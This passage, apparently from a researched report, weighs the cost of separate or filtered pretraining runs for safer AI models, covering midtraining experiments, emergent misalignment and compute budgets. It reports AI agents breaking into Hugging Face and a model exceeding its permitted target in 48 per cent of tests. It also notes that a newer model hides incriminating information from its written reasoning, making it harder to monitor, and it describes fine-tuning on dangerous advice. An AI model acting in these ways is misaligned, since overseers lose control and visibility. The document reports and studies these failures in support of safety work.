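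Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents gave an uplift of 34 per cent after fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, its reasoning often discussed the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them word for word, but it still chose the cheapest crew.

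Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition, and one trading game can't represent every alignment problem. They also expect frontier developers to have better methods than the public ones they used. But real post-training data surely contains more than a few examples that reward the wrong motive, so the conflict they created is mild by comparison. Their models, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were trained on the documents after ordinary pretraining, so the results don't rule out that documents spread across a full run would hold up better. That is the one finding that could justify the extra 91 or more units.

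### A second attempt at emergent misalignment

Some of the researchers behind the 6.9-billion-parameter models tried again to solve the problem that their good examples had not solved. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a base model a new token that stands for a quarantine mode. The midtraining documents explain that an AI may misbehave in this mode, for research purposes, and behaves well outside it. The team then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. They hoped the model would attribute the bad advice to quarantine mode and still behave well outside it.

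This partly worked in a 120-billion-parameter model given 600 million tokens of midtraining. The rate of risky advice was 21 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for a model that was given the same instructions but had no special midtraining. Broader misbehaviour fell from 41 to 17 per cent. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to ordinary use, as a developer would want from a mixed dataset.

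However, instructions similar to those in the fine-tuning data brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The results also did not hold up reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

Inoculation prompting is a cheaper alternative. The developer tells the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, and removes that instruction afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues found that this led to less risky advice than their own method and about the same amount of broader misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting needs no midtraining, so it works on any shared base model.

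## 2025–2026: What a separate run costs a developer at the frontier

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, for which even a full pretraining run is cheap. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $40,000 at $2 an hour. For a frontier developer, a separate pretraining run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes several months.

### The price of one run

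Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated what it cost to train GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. It puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (partly from satellite images), the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

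The low ends multiply to about $130 million and the high ends to $1.2 billion, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

For models whose compute is easier to estimate, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for most models. They put utilisation, the fraction of that speed a run reaches, at 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. At 25 per cent and $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 takes about $2.4 million of compute. Pretraining GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, takes between $22 million and $112 million. A second base model at the level of an older flagship therefore costs much less than a second copy of the newest one.

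No estimate of similar quality appears to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a Chinese business report, cites Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, as saying that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship launched in September, was the company's first model to use more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. It gives no source for the duration and calculates the cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by those days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so the cost is plausible but not measured.

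### Experiments cost more than the final run

A developer can train a second base model without repeating all the research behind the first. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training runs of their released models, including post-training, with the companies' total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs, % |
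|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher, because research jobs leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

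If a developer already knows which architecture, data mix and settings work, it can repeat only the final runs, which would add about a tenth to its R&D compute spending based on OpenAI's 2024 figures. It is reasonable to assume the developer knows this for a filtered copy of the general base, which uses the same recipe with some documents removed. The assumption is less reasonable for a science-only model, because the developer would have to work out a new data mix, decide how many times to repeat scarce text, and find new tasks for reinforcement learning. It would then also have to repeat some of the other nine-tenths of its R&D compute spending.

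Denain and Wu looked for a related saving in their own data. Companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies and wide error bars, the evidence is inconclusive.

Budgets have since grown quickly. Epoch AI projects a cost of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 and reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026. At the price Infobae gives, a second Astra run would cost 1 to 2 per cent of that $50 billion.

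Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its planned share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the half-year spending went on training, research and internal use. A $500 million run would equal about 8 per cent of that $5.93 billion, or about half of the second-quarter operating profit.

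When a company is short of chips, a separate run can also cost it revenue from customers it can't serve. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the half-year and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving compute. If a $500 million run displaced paying customers at that average rate, Anthropic would give up about $3.4 billion in revenue. The actual loss might well be smaller, since the customers it turned away may have paid less than average, but it could easily exceed the cost of the run.

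### Reinforcement learning and the second base

It is hard to find out how developers now divide a frontier run's compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, from o1-preview to the December 2024 preview of o3, Epoch AI assumed additional training worth 1 to 30 per cent of the base model's compute. That range is very wide and describes an early stage of the method.

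Reinforcement learning has become more important since then, but developers still invest in pretraining. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In its analysis of that decision, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training productively. When OpenAI launched Astra, it credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (*GPT-6 Astra*).

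More reinforcement learning makes pretraining a smaller share of a separate model's cost but raises the total. In the running example, a product with its own base costs 105 units, 100 of them for pretraining. Suppose that a developer also spends 50 units on general reinforcement learning to turn its main base into a capable reasoning model. Ordinary products start from that reasoning model and add only 5 units each. The product with its own base can't use it and needs its own 50 units of reinforcement learning, so it costs 155. Pretraining falls from 95 to 65 per cent of the product's cost, while the total rises by almost half.

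The exception is a product that needs its own reinforcement learning anyway, as AlphaProof did.

The developer could avoid repeating the 50 units through distillation, by training the new base on answers from its finished general model. Competitors already do something similar without permission. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But if the new base is meant to exclude a subject, the general model's answers could teach it that subject, so the developer would have to filter them as carefully as the original corpus. Filtering would be even harder for a science-only model, because an assistant's explanations are full of assumptions about what a human reader knows and wants.

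### How many releases one base supports

Olmo 3 is still one of the clearest documented cases of a shared base, because its developers published every stage. For closed models, outsiders mostly have to infer which releases are related.

Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built five reasoning models (o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the o3 preview) on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It also lists GPT-4o's image generation, a computer-using agent and SearchGPT as primarily updates of GPT-4o. If that is right, two pretraining runs supported ten releases, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini themselves, which matches the five products per base in the running example. This lineage is an informed guess, since OpenAI did not supply it.

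Products can also share a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. It had already added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 19 days after Astra's launch, but the shared name doesn't establish that the models have the same base.

A product built on its own base model doesn't get the improvements a developer later makes to its shared base. If OpenAI improves the post-training of its general base five times in a year, it has to do five more rounds of work on the separate base or let that base fall behind.

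### Months of training, weeks of lead

Epoch AI (2026) finds that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. The GPT-4.5 run took an estimated 13 to 24 weeks, not counting any separate post-training. A leading developer that held back its general product while training a safer base model from scratch would therefore usually lose the lead well before the base model was ready.

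The comparison is rough, because a developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. It also applies only if the safer model would replace the general one. If the developer releases the general model on schedule and sells the safer one to laboratories later, a delay of several months affects only the safer model. But a frontier developer may not have enough hardware to train both at once. According to Infobae, Nvidia's chief executive expects the next OpenAI model to use 400,000 GPUs, which could fill the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra.

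A late branch fits much better into the available time. If it covers a tenth of a 90-to-165-day run, it takes 9 to 17 days, leaving roughly a month of a seven-week lead for post-training and tests. OpenAI has already accepted a delay of this length. It reported pausing some frontier training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

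Full runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and argues that there is little reason to go beyond about nine months. A developer with a fixed release date can start earlier to gain training time, but then has to commit to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g per year, the useful result of a run of length L is proportional to

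L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from cheaper hardware, so

L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

On current trends, runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

At the same rates, the cost of a given result falls about fourfold each year (3 × 1.35), or by about half in six months. A developer that doesn't need to release a special-purpose model right away could therefore train its base six months after the general one and pay about half as much. Customers would get a model six months behind the frontier, which may be acceptable in a chemistry laboratory but probably not in a product that competes with the newest assistants.

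### What developers say they filter

Developers already change their pretraining data for safety, though they publish few details. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. This evidence shows little about how much text each company removes or how much the removal reduces a model's abilities.

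OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training content, which EU law requires, lists quality filtering, removal of duplicates and safety filtering before training, as well as steps to reduce personal information. The system card's shorter section on training data mentions the company's data processing pipeline and personal information, but gives no figure for the compute used in filtering or the model's loss of ability.

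Most of the available measurements come from research models, such as those in *Deep Ignorance* and in Anthropic's experiment with weapons data. A filter that doesn't visibly lower a small model's scores on general tests could still remove data that a frontier model needs for advanced biology, and only a developer with a frontier model can test for this.

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's alignment improvements range from "the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that reduction came from the pretraining data. Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, because it is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.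 Too much changed between the two models for outsiders to attribute any one difference to pretraining.

### The objection from speed

A critic of separate pretraining runs can object that they leave little room to correct mistakes. In the four months that a full run may take, a team could instead train ten 12-day branches from late checkpoints of an existing run, correcting each one using the results of the last. If it spends those months on a single new base model, it has to choose the corpus at the start and may discover only at the end that the filter missed something or removed too much.

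Post-training can also address unforeseen problems that come to light after a pretraining run has finished. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By early September, the company had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions, and had built a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope. On that test, without production safeguards, Sol went beyond the permitted target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The test is OpenAI's own, and some of the improvement may come from Astra's new base model.

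Epoch AI thinks OpenAI passed up additional training that would have made GPT-5 more capable, because the time and compute were hard to justify under strong market pressure. A company that won't wait for a more capable model is unlikely to wait for a safer but weaker one, particularly if a competitor is about to release something.

Cost is a strong argument against a second pretraining run at the frontier, but a much weaker one against changing a run the developer already planned.

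### Using the next scheduled run

Developers have to train new base models to stay competitive, as OpenAI did for Astra. A safety team can therefore prepare its data in advance and add it to the next shared pretraining run, which the company would pay for anyway.

Adding synthetic documents in the same proportion as Tice and colleagues did would add about $4 million to the cost of a $390 million run, or nothing if the documents replaced other text. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, and a developer can reuse such a collection in later runs. Their method also leaves the network's architecture and training algorithm unchanged, which matters to engineers who don't want to risk an expensive run on something unfamiliar.

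Filtering also adds little compute to a large run, and the team can train small trial models to find large errors in the filter before that run begins. If an error remains, the team can fix what it can in post-training and correct the corpus for the next generation of models.

The added documents reduced general ability, so the supporters' claim that the approach loses nothing is too strong. A developer might accept that reduction in one specialised model but not in its flagship. The data also has to be ready before training starts, and a team that misses the date may have to wait many months. Outsiders don't know how often closed developers start again from random weights, because a model with a new name can be built on an old base.

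Even so, the argument is an adequate reply to the objection about speed for any measure that leaves the base model suitable for general sale. The proposals differ greatly in whether they do so.

| Proposal | Can the next common base include it? | What the developer still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about well-behaved AI | Yes, and a late branch may be enough | About 1% of tokens, some loss of ability |
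| Marks for good and bad text | Yes | Labelling, and preferences chosen before the run |
| Filtering a narrow dangerous subject | Yes, if few customers need it | The filter, and restoring the subject for trusted users |
| Removable modules | Perhaps, but the largest test had 5 billion parameters | Changes to the network, and unsolved post-training |
| Training only on science | No | The whole run and its post-training |

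A developer can't sell a model trained only on science as its general model, because an assistant that knows nothing about people can't edit a letter or understand a vague request. The developer still has to train a general model, so the science model is always an additional run, however often it trains new base models.

A separate pretraining run can cost less than a frontier one. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the pretraining compute for Galactica's largest model would cost about $700,000, and the shortage of suitable text limits how much more a developer could usefully spend. A frontier company could easily afford this. It would find it harder to make the model good enough to be worth using, and to pay for new reinforcement learning in each generation without income from a mass-market product.

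Broader filtering comes closer to the same problem. Most customers won't notice if a base model lacks detailed virology, but removing all of biology would drive away drug companies, universities and hospitals. If the developer removed everything about human behaviour, hardly anyone would want the common base model, and the next scheduled run would be of no use.
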